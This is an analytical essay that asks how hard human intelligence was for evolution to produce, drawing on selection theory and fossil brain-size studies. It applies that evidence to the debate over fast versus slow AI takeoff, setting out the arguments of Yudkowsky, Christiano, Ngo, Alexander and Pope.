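Neurons evolved once, or perhaps twice if comb jellies evolved theirs independently. Separate lineages then evolved complex brains, sophisticated learning, tool use and flexible problem-solving from simple nervous systems. Unless their common ancestors were unusually lucky, probably no stage on the way to those abilities was extraordinarily hard.

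Among living animals, only humans have language with an open-ended grammar and technology that improves over many generations. Both have partial precursors in other species. Mills and colleagues quote Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found no higher human ability without a precursor in other animals. Several human relatives may also have come close. Neanderthals made complex tools, and biologists still debate whether our species drove them to extinction. But Neanderthals shared an ancestor with us less than a million years ago, so even if they had language, that would not show that language can evolve from a very different starting point.

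Convergence is therefore evidence about how worm-like ancestors evolved into animals as intelligent as crows or apes, but not about how apes evolved into humans capable of engineering. That last step may have required a very improbable change in the brain, or it may have required an ordinary primate brain in an unusual animal with free hands, a long life and companions who shared food and knowledge. We can't determine which by comparing species, because only one lineage has evolved that far.

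## Was the evolution of intelligence slow because better brains are hard to find?

Brain volume in the human lineage roughly tripled over the last three million years. This slow growth may mean that better brains were hard to find, or only that larger ones brought little net benefit. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how fast brains can evolve when selection favours larger ones.

### How fast selection can work

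Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

S is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genes they can pass on. Suppose brains in a population average 1,000 cubic centimetres, the animals that breed average 1,020, and heritability is 0.5. The next generation will average 1,010, an increase of 1 per cent. If brains kept growing by 1 per cent a generation, they would triple in about 110 generations, which for people is less than 3,000 years.

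The breeder's equation describes a population that already has plenty of genetic variation. A new mutation starts with a single carrier, who may die young for reasons that have nothing to do with the mutation. If carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others, in a population of N individuals, then approximately:

Chance of spreading through the population = 2s

Time to spread = 2 ln(N) / s generations

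A mutation with a 1 per cent reproductive advantage (s = 0.01) in a population of 10,000 has a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population; otherwise it disappears. If it does spread, it takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years in humans. In a population of a million, it would take only about 50 per cent longer. A 10 per cent advantage would cut the original time to 4,600 years. To convey how slow this is, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading.

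### How many improvements can spread at once?

Many useful mutations can spread at the same time, but J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of evolutionary genetics, argued in 1957 that there is a limit. For a new version of a gene to replace the old one, animals with the old version must die young or have fewer offspring, and a population can bear only so many of these losses without shrinking. Haldane estimated that the losses needed for one replacement add up to about 30 times the size of the population. If these losses remove a tenth of every generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. At that rate, the human lineage has had time for only about 800 replacements since its split from chimpanzees.

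Haldane counted the deaths required for each gene replacement separately. If animals with many inferior genes tend to die first, each death advances several replacements at once, so the limit is less strict than his calculation suggests.

Other biologists have expressed the limit as an amount of information. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, so specifying it takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it could hold 6 billion bits. It probably holds far less, because many of its letters are partly random.

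Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measured the information that selection adds by comparing how likely each evolutionary outcome is with selection and without it. They proved that this information can't grow faster than a certain rate:

Bits gained per generation ≤ k · N · C

C = Σ x · w · log₂(w)

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. For each genotype, x is its share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population leaves 20 per cent more offspring than average and the other half 20 per cent fewer, C is about 0.03.

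Kimura and others had put the limit at C itself, which for a population of 10,000 is 20,000 times lower. Their limit is right for very strong selection, where much of the variation in fitness goes into making a gene spread faster rather than making it more likely to spread in the end. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, a population of 40 had 1,000 genes, each with a version that raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection added less than a tenth of a bit at each gene but 88 bits in total, enough to shift the trait they controlled far from its random value.

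With a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the new limit is 600 bits per generation. Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that comes to 18 megabytes, whereas the old limit would allow less than one kilobyte. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution sustained this rate, since some selection was probably strong and some may have undone earlier gains. The total also has to cover everything selection affects, including digestion and disease resistance. But their proof makes it hard to argue that brains evolved slowly because selection had no capacity left for them.

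### How fast did brains actually grow?

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* three million years ago and 1,350–1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. Tripling from 450 to 1,350 over 120,000 generations is an average increase of just under 0.001 per cent per generation.

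The pace of brain growth varied. *The big brain teaser* (Barras, 2024) reports an analysis by the anthropologist Gerhard Weber that divides the growth into three periods. The table compares these periods with the guppies bred for brain size, assuming that the large-brained and small-brained lines changed by the same amount.

| Period | Brain volume | Average change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million to 2 million years ago | 360 to 450 cm³ | 0.0001% |
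| 2 million to 110,000 years ago | 450 to 1,350 cm³ | 0.0015% |
| 110,000 to 50,000 years ago | 1,350 to 1,500 cm³ | 0.004% |
| Guppies, first two generations | relative size only | about 2% |

Even in the fastest period, human brains grew about 500 times more slowly than the guppies' brains changed.

The breeder's equation shows how little selection such slow growth requires. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 fossil skulls covering 3.19 million years. Brain volume grew by 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, is about 10 per cent of brain volume. If heritability was 0.5 and brains averaged 1,000 cubic centimetres, the individuals who bred needed brains that were, on average, only 0.02 cubic centimetres larger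 than the population's, which is less than half a drop of water.

Selection is unlikely to have stayed so weak and steady for three million years. It was probably often stronger, but favoured larger brains at some times and smaller ones at others, so most of its effects cancelled out.

Gingerich's work offers some support for this. He compared every pair of dates in the series and found that brain size seemed to change much faster over short intervals than over long ones. Extended to a single generation, this pattern gives a change of 0.15 standard deviations, about 1.5 per cent of brain volume, which is typical of the rates biologists measure in living populations. Random changes of that size in each generation would typically have moved brain size by about 54 standard deviations over the whole period, four times as far as it moved. On these figures, selection must often have held brain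 size in place.

But the estimate for a single generation is unreliable. The series has fewer than three skulls per date on average, so two dates can differ because of which individuals happened to fossilise. When Gingerich grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, the estimate fell to 0.009 standard deviations. Random changes of that size would typically add up to only about 3 standard deviations, so selection would have had to favour larger brains overall. We therefore can't tell from the skulls how much brain size fluctuated from one generation to the next.

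### Is breeding a fair comparison?

A breeding experiment overstates what natural selection could do over a long period. It starts with genetic variants that the population already has. Progress slows as these become common, and continued growth eventually needs new mutations. The gap between the guppy lines grew by 4.5 percentage points per generation at first, but by only about 2 points per generation between the second and fifth generations.

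Side effects also build up. The large-brained guppies had fewer young, which mattered little in a tank where the experimenters chose the parents. In the wild, each further increase in brain size would have had to make up for a larger loss of fertility.

A larger brain isn't necessarily better designed. Breeding can change brain size quickly, but this doesn't show that evolution can quickly find new ways to connect neurons.

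These objections narrow the gap but don't remove it. Human brain volume still varies, and much of the variation is genetic, so our ancestors probably never ran out of variants for larger brains. Net selection already includes the side effects. Weak or fluctuating net selection therefore remains the best explanation for the slow growth in volume. We can't tell from skull measurements how long evolution took to find better wiring.

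### Steady growth or bursts?

In Gingerich's series, brain volume changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between these phases are blurred, and when he grouped the skulls into periods of 50,000 years instead of 100,000, he could no longer distinguish the two phases of growth from random change. He found no simple explanation for the phases in the record of climate, other animals or human behaviour.

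In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined whether brains grew within species or mainly when new species appeared. They used 285 measurements from hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Many of the fossils have uncertain dates, body sizes and relationships, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees.

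Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew relative to body size within hominin species. Once they accounted for this growth, they found no separate trend between species. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, an earlier paper, also found that growth accelerated. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains did not grow in brief bursts separated by long periods without change. They also reject a single constant pressure on all hominins, because the pace of growth differed between species.

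*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fossils. It describes repeated periods when brains did not grow, both within regions and across Africa and Eurasia, and argues that growth within species would have been smoother. The disagreement is partly about method, because Gingerich arranged skulls by date and ignored species and body size, while Püschel and colleagues took both into account. On either reading, the strength of selection for larger brains changed over time.

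Larger brains were evidently not an advantage everywhere, since some hominins kept small brains or evolved them. According to Barras, *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 425 cubic centimetres and survived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was no more than about 550 cubic centimetres, lived in southern Africa until at least 235,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that brain mass also decreased in some other primate lineages.

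Small brains did not rule out skilled behaviour either. Barras describes *Homo erectus* at Gona in Ethiopia making hand-axes 1.6 million years ago, although some individuals there had brains less than half the size of ours.

### Have human brains shrunk?

In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues proposed that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge held by the group, which made a large brain less necessary.

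Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls were spread very unevenly over time. Of the 987 skulls, 578 were in the most recent group, dated to about 100 years ago, and only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged brain size within each century, so that the many recent skulls did not dominate, they found no decrease in brain size.

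DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives one unusual skull from a poorly documented century as much weight as hundreds from a well-documented one. In their revised data, the average for *Homo sapiens* is 1,458 cubic centimetres before 11,700 years ago and about 1,300 today. Other large collections of recent skulls and brains also showed a decrease, usually of 100–150 cubic centimetres.

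The evidence that brains shrank is better than the evidence for when they shrank. If the decrease took place over the last 10,000 years, brains shrank by 0.02–0.03 per cent per generation, at least four times as fast as they grew in the fastest period in the table. But bodies became smaller too, and some of the change could reflect poorer childhood nutrition rather than genes, so we can't tell from the decrease how fast selection was acting.

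Both sides agree that brain size in *Homo sapiens* showed no trend before this period. That conflicts with Weber's finding of rapid growth between 110,000 and 50,000 years ago, and with Püschel and colleagues' finding that brains grew quickly within our species. The disagreement shows how much the findings depend on which skulls researchers include and how they group them.

### Did larger brains evolve as a by-product?

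A trait can evolve even if selection doesn't act on it directly. A more general form of the breeder's equation describes several traits at once:

Change in each trait = G · β

β lists how much each trait affects fitness when the others stay the same, and G describes how the traits vary together genetically. If the genes that enlarge one trait also enlarge another, selection on the second will change the first.

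*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model of human brain evolution. Each female in the model divides her energy between her brain, the ovarian follicles about to release eggs, and the rest of her body, and her genes determine the split at each age. A larger brain allows her to learn more skills, and skills bring in more energy. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, and her fertility depends only on these follicles.

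Adult brains in the model grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although only follicles affected fitness directly. Females who put more energy into their brains when young became more skilled, which gave them more energy for follicles later in life. Selection for fertility at later ages therefore also enlarged the brain.

In González-Forero's model, brain size depended on how females obtained food and how much they gained from further learning. Human-sized brains evolved when females faced 60 per cent of their challenges alone and learning continued to bring substantial returns, perhaps because culture provided more to learn. Cooperation led to smaller brains, since a female could rely on her partners' skills. By changing only such conditions, González-Forero reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, one less accurately than the others.

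González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility. In the model, a larger brain can bring in more food and so increase the number of follicles. Brain size has no direct effect on fitness because the calculation of direct effects holds that number constant. When González-Forero included such indirect effects, selection at first favoured larger brains at every age, which this report calls net selection for larger brains.

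The model's path to *Homo sapiens* fits the fossil skulls fairly well, but its Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach full brain size too early, and its *Homo habilis* brains swing implausibly between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. The matches in adult size are also less impressive than they seem, because the modellers set three of the 26 parameters to produce them. An earlier study by another researcher concluded that direct selection for brain size must have driven its growth, but did not consider selection on other traits such as fertility.

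The model can't explain why brain growth took so long, because González-Forero and Gómez-Robles convert its steps into years by assuming that each step lasts 11,500 years. The model also doesn't test whether better brains are hard to find. Its genes control only how energy is divided between tissues, and a larger brain automatically supports more skill, so new wiring never has to evolve. González-Forero says that the model shows why human brain size could have evolved, but not why it did.

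### When evolution has to wait for a mutation

Natural selection can only spread variants that already exist, and better wiring may require a mutation that nobody in the population carries. Suppose one mutation would help, and it arises once in every 100 million copies of a gene, about the rate at which a given letter of human DNA changes. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies, so the mutation appears about once in 5,000 generations. If it gives a 1 per cent advantage, only one appearance in 50 spreads through the population. The average wait for that appearance is 250,000 generations, or more than six million years, and the mutation then takes 46,000 years to spread.

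But if any of 1,000 different mutations would help equally, the average wait falls to 250 generations. So how hard it is for evolution to find a better brain depends largely on how many useful mutations are available. Nobody knows that number for any stage of human brain evolution.

Evolution also has no foresight. Mutations don't arise more often when they would be useful, and selection can't preserve a harmful part just because a later change would make it valuable. Each intermediate step must therefore improve fitness, or at least do little harm. A mutation that reduces fitness by 1 per cent has practically no chance of spreading through a population of 10,000 animals by luck, even if one further mutation would more than offset the loss.

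Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with freely rotating wheels. Cells have a very efficient one in ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule they use to carry energy. But evolution has invented such wheels only a handful of times, because a series of useful intermediate forms is hard to find, especially for an organ that must grow from living tissue. An engineer, by contrast, can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it.

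Changes that depend on each other cause a further delay. If mutation B is useful only in animals that also have mutation A, selection barely favors B until A is common. When one animal in 1,000 carries A and one in 1,000 carries B, only about one in a million has both, and sexual reproduction usually separates them in its descendants. If a third mutation depends on both, selection barely favors it until A and B are common.

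If every such change takes 1,840 generations to spread, only about 130 can follow one another in the time since the split from chimpanzees, even if each mutation is available as soon as it becomes useful. The number could be higher, because a mutation can start spreading before everyone has the one it depends on, and mutations with larger advantages spread faster. Changes that don't depend on each other can also spread at the same time. Yudkowsky uses this limit on successive changes to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though selection on them probably became much more intense.

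### What can slow evolution tell us about difficulty?

The slow growth of brain volume is weak evidence of how hard larger brains were to find, because genetic variants affecting brain size were probably available throughout. The time it took for wiring to improve could be evidence that better wiring was hard to find, but fossil skulls don't show when it improved or how strongly selection favoured it.

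A long breeding experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would select a large population of animals for problem-solving over thousands of generations, and feed them well enough that a larger brain's energy needs hardly mattered. If the animals stopped improving despite a steady supply of new mutations, better designs would probably be hard for evolution to find. If they kept improving, intelligence's slow evolution in nature would more likely reflect weak net selection. The guppy experiment was far too short to test this, and it selected for brain size rather than intelligence.

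Weak selection doesn't show that better brains are easy to find, either. If intelligence brings little net benefit, most mutations that improve it disappear without leaving a trace of how common they were, so many good designs could have arisen or hardly any.

If the breeding population averaged 10,000 individuals, only about 2.4 billion bred in the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, less than a third of the number of people alive today. A blind search of that size was enough to turn the brain of an ape-like ancestor into a human one. This doesn't set a firm upper limit on how hard better brains are to find, because our ancestors may have been extraordinarily lucky, and the observer-selection effect means we can't tell from their success alone whether they were.

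## Does the rise of humans point to a fast takeoff?

Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor six million years ago, and people now build nuclear power stations while chimpanzees make only simple tools. Many who expect a fast takeoff regard this as their best example, because a modest change to an ape's brain seems to have enormously increased its abilities.

Yudkowsky gives the most detailed version of the argument. He uses the brain's energy consumption to infer how valuable extra thinking was to our ancestors, and fossil dates to infer whether brains became harder to improve as they got better.

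### Why a more efficient brain might have shrunk

An animal can use a unit of energy in any organ. Suppose one more kilocalorie a day would raise a hominin's expected offspring by 0.3 per cent if it went to the immune system, but by only 0.1 per cent if it went to the brain. Selection would favour individuals who used less energy in the brain and more in the immune system. Each further kilocalorie would help the immune system a little less, and the shift would stop when an extra kilocalorie was equally useful in both organs. A species near this equilibrium should therefore gain about the same fitness from the last unit of energy used in each organ.

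Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. Yudkowsky compares this to buying more efficient light bulbs. If your rooms are already as bright as you like, you keep them that way and pay less. Similarly, if a hominin can already outwit every deer it hunts, more thinking brings it no benefit, and selection should shrink its brain and free energy for other uses. But cheaper light can also lead people to light rooms they used to leave dark and spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that better wiring had made each unit of brain more valuable. On his account, larger brains must have kept adding substantial thinking, and more thinking must have kept adding substantial fitness.

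A small model shows what this inference can establish. Let B be the size of the brain, a the amount of thinking each unit of brain does, and c the fitness lost for each unit of brain. The size that maximises fitness depends on how quickly the benefits of thinking diminish:

Benefit = √(a · B): best size B = a / (4c²)

Benefit = ln(a · B): best size B = 1 / c

If the benefit of thinking grows with its square root, doubling the benefit takes four times as much thinking, but a brain three times as efficient should still become three times as large. If the benefit grows with the logarithm, efficiency has no effect on the best size, and if returns diminish even faster, a more efficient brain should shrink. So if hominin brains grew because their wiring improved, returns on thinking diminished more slowly than the logarithm implies, though they may still have diminished.

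The argument also has a gap. In the model, lowering c, the fitness lost per unit of brain, enlarges the brain in both cases even if its wiring doesn't improve. Under logarithmic returns, brains triple if c falls by two thirds. Richer food, food sharing and help with children probably did lower c, so we can't assume that brains grew because they had become more efficient.

Another reason Yudkowsky thinks wiring improved is that human evolution took so long. He expects organs to change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, the change should have taken much less time. But selection for larger brains seems to have been weak or inconsistent for most of that time, which could explain the delay just as well.

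He also acknowledges that fitness and cognition may not rise together. The mathematician John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of his time, had only one child. Fitness can also rise much more than cognition. If everyone competes to mate with whoever seems smartest, a tiny advantage in cognition brings a large advantage in fitness. An AI system working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better than its rivals.

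For these reasons, Yudkowsky says that we can learn very little from brain growth about the size of the returns. He concludes only that the path from *Australopithecus* to humans did not require a hundredfold larger brain, even with all the improvements in wiring. That is evidence against theories on which each small gain in intelligence requires a large multiple of the previous hardware. We can't infer from it how hard the improvements in wiring were to find.

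Better wiring and larger brains may also have reinforced each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1 per cent. It would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Likewise, an improvement in wiring does more in a large brain, and a large brain is more useful if it is well wired. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system could enter a similar loop merely because its developers gave it far more computing power, but he sees little way to estimate the probability.

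### Did progress slow as brains improved?

Yudkowsky's argument from dates compares the roughly 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. One could object that these species are arbitrary markers and that the earlier step may have been the larger one. Yudkowsky replies that brain sizes, tools and signs of speech all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. But none of these measures intelligence directly, and hand-axes stayed in use for a very long time, which hardly suggests steady progress.

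He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should be close behind us, since the leader would have slowed down. Poison fits this pattern, as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. If full grammar had been much harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, he would expect chimpanzees to have acquired a protolanguage while humans were evolving full grammar.

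Our ancestors had close competitors, including the Neanderthals, but these died out. The wide gap between people and the next cleverest living animal therefore partly reflects which species survived. Chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had favoured language given how they lived.

Selection on hominin brains may also have intensified, since competition between people depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that it became a thousand times stronger, in which case rapid progress would reflect stronger selection rather than easy improvements. He replies that most mutations with very little benefit disappear by chance even when selection on brains is strong, so each successful improvement must have brought a reasonable gain in fitness.

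But a smaller cognitive gain can raise fitness just as much if intelligence has become more valuable, and culture could have made it so. In a group with few skills to teach, a slightly better memory might raise an individual's fitness by 0.5 per cent, while in a group with many skills, the same improvement might raise it by 2 per cent. Each mutation could then have added less to intelligence than the one before and still spread just as fast. This is a fairly ordinary explanation, though Yudkowsky thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to find diminishing returns in this way.

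### Selection for something else

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely because developers will usually be able to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system before they build the system itself. The rise of humans is a difficult case for this argument because no slightly less capable species built slightly worse rockets before humans built theirs.

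He answers that natural selection wasn't favouring the abilities that later made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's fitness depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection for those changes. Selection could improve these abilities quickly once hominins began to benefit from them. Fitness, which selection acts on, may have risen gradually throughout.

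Christiano adds that selection can't favour a skill because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, but the benefits of shared knowledge go largely to the group. A hominin who taught a neighbour's child to make a hand-axe might strengthen the group without leaving any more descendants.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares evolution on this account to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, although the products are hardly better than before. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so if a simple change made a system ten times more useful, they would probably make it as soon as they could. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily,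 though according to Alexander he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

If Christiano is right, the rise of humans isn't evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff. The argument for a slow takeoff has to rest on other evidence, mainly the history of other technologies.

### Would developers miss something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) examines two claims behind Christiano's reply. He gives a 50 per cent probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives 30 per cent to the second, that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15 per cent. Ngo treats these numbers as very rough and says the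 exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

He also gives rough probabilities to three explanations of why other animals have so little culture:

- Selection did not directly favour cultural skills (45 per cent).
- Such skills are of little use to an animal without near-human memory, abstraction and social understanding (40 per cent).
- Such skills are too complex for less intelligent animals to evolve (15 per cent).

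Only the explanation about what selection favoured fits Christiano's reply well. If culture becomes useful only once an animal has several other abilities, a breeder selecting chimpanzees for usefulness might also see little progress and then a jump. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill is lost after 10 attempts on average. At 95 per cent, it is lost after 20, so a small improvement in copying can double how long a skill survives. But skills differ in difficulty, so as animals became better learners, they might retain one new skill after another, and their culture as a whole could grow smoothly.

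Developers can also overlook important ideas. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced AI but were neglected after Minsky and Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Computing power grows while an idea is overlooked, so an idea that would have brought a modest improvement in one decade might bring a huge one in the next. Developers also can't always train directly for the abilities they want. If they train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, some useful ability may emerge as abruptly as culture did in hominins.

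However, Christiano's reply can hold even if developers understand little about why their systems improve. If they keep whichever version is more useful, usefulness will usually increase in small steps. His reply fails only if several components are nearly worthless until the last one is in place, or if developers neglect a productive approach until they can pursue it on a very large scale. Ngo calls the reply plausible but "far from fully convincing".

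### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that AI progress should look somewhat different if developers select for general ability, which evolution did not. But he thought Christiano had missed what human evolution shows about minds. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could later design a nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small genetic change to an ape must have improved its descendants' performance in a great many fields at once. He argued that designs with this property therefore exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could find one too.

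Christiano expected developers to find weak versions of such a design first. He argued that AI systems will be mediocre at improving AI before they become very good at it. They might first double the pace of research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky replied that even a continuous change can have abrupt effects. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million.

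The two men struggled to find a prediction that would test their views before a takeoff. Christiano expected AI coding assistants to become steadily more valuable. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Coding assistants have since become more useful over many versions, much as Christiano expected. That is some evidence for his view of AI products, but little evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which allows for steady progress until some system crosses a threshold.

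Alexander estimates how long the step from apes to humans would take if AI progressed in proportion to evolution. He dates the start of animal evolution to 500 million years ago and the start of AI research to a conference in 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between the apes and us correspond to about one year of AI research. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, and I agree because the starting points are arbitrary. The exchange persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee example much weight.

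### How do children compare with apes?

Both sides of the dispute so far assume that human brains are far more capable than ape brains. But people learn most of what they know from others. Human brains have not grown since people began farming, and may have shrunk, so larger brains can't explain any of the progress from farming to computers.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people are generally more intelligent than apes or mainly better at learning from each other. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick to reach food. Six were social, such as following a pointing finger or solving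 a problem after watching someone else do it. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds of task.

| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children were far ahead on the social tasks but level with chimpanzees on the physical ones. Chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, and use these skills to acquire most of their other distinctive abilities.

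In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins object that this study and others like it confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had grown up with people who pointed at things, and a parent sat with them during the tests, while the apes were tested through a barrier. Leavens and colleagues cite an earlier study of whether apes and children could use a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. The apes did worse on average, but the two raised among people did about as well as the children. Two apes are a very small sample, though the objection applies to any social task that depends on human gestures. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) describes a related complaint by the primatologist Christophe Boesch that researchers demand proof of imitation or teaching before they credit apes with culture but take both for granted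 in people.

The physical tasks also have problems. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. A test that barely separates monkeys from apes may also miss differences between apes and people. Age complicates the comparison too, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of development ahead. If a developing human brain already does as well on these tasks as a nearly adult chimpanzee's, one could take the result as evidence that people do have more general intelligence.

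The social difference may also have a simple origin. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (Kliesch, 2025) traces it to the first year of life. Moore (2025) summarises the idea in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*: a young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, whereas a human baby is alert but can barely move, so it learns by watching its caregivers. If Kliesch is right, slower physical development could have produced much of the human talent for learning from others, and a small evolutionary change would have had a very large effect.

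We also can't neatly separate social learning from general intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two species of orangutan. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. This fits the idea that animals with more opportunity to learn from others also evolve to be better at working things out for themselves. In hominins, culture could have both substituted for individual intelligence and caused it to increase.

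### Knowledge that outlives the learner

Cumulative culture can make progress accelerate sharply even if individual brains hardly change. Suppose each generation discovers an amount of knowledge d and keeps a share r of what the previous generation knew. If r is less than 1, total knowledge levels off:

Total knowledge = d / (1 − r)

If the young learn nothing from their elders, each generation knows only what it discovers itself, d. If they retain half, knowledge levels off at 2d. At 90 per cent retention it levels off at 10d, and at 99 per cent at 100d. If they retain everything, knowledge grows by d every generation without limit. A modest improvement in retention can therefore greatly increase how much the animals know, even though they never get better at discovering things.

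This could be a one-time gain. In the same model, once retention is perfect, knowledge grows by only d per generation, and retention can't improve further. Growth can speed up again only if each generation discovers more. If humans owe their surge to crossing this threshold, we shouldn't expect a further improvement in intelligence to bring another surge of the same kind.

Yudkowsky agrees that any credit we give to language, writing and a large population can't also go to better brains. But he doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He also suspects that people are barely over the threshold, since we pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills to thousands of others. He concedes that the first step across could still have brought most of the gain. As a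 counterexample, he offers the printing press, which made sharing knowledge more efficient long after people had learned to write. The industrial revolution followed it.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses the cultural explanation to argue against forecasting AI from evolution. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad jump in an AI system's abilities. Pope points out that animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes reliably reach the next generation. He estimates that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. He calculates that even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of this learning, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

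That figure is much too precise, because Pope treats an adjustment to one brain and a generation of natural selection as roughly equal units, even though selection can act on many genes at once. Under the limit that Hledík and colleagues derived, a population of 10,000 could gain up to 600 bits in a generation. If each surviving brain adjustment is worth one bit, a single person's 120,000 adjustments would make culture only 200 times as fast as evolution. That is still much faster, so Pope's main point holds.

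Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put a large share of their computing power directly into training, and they can reuse data and methods from one model to the next. They don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. They often train new models from scratch, but each one typically uses so much more computation than the last that they would gain only a limited amount by saving the earlier work. He concludes that the cause of the human surge is missing from AI development, so the surge is no evidence of how fast AI will improve.

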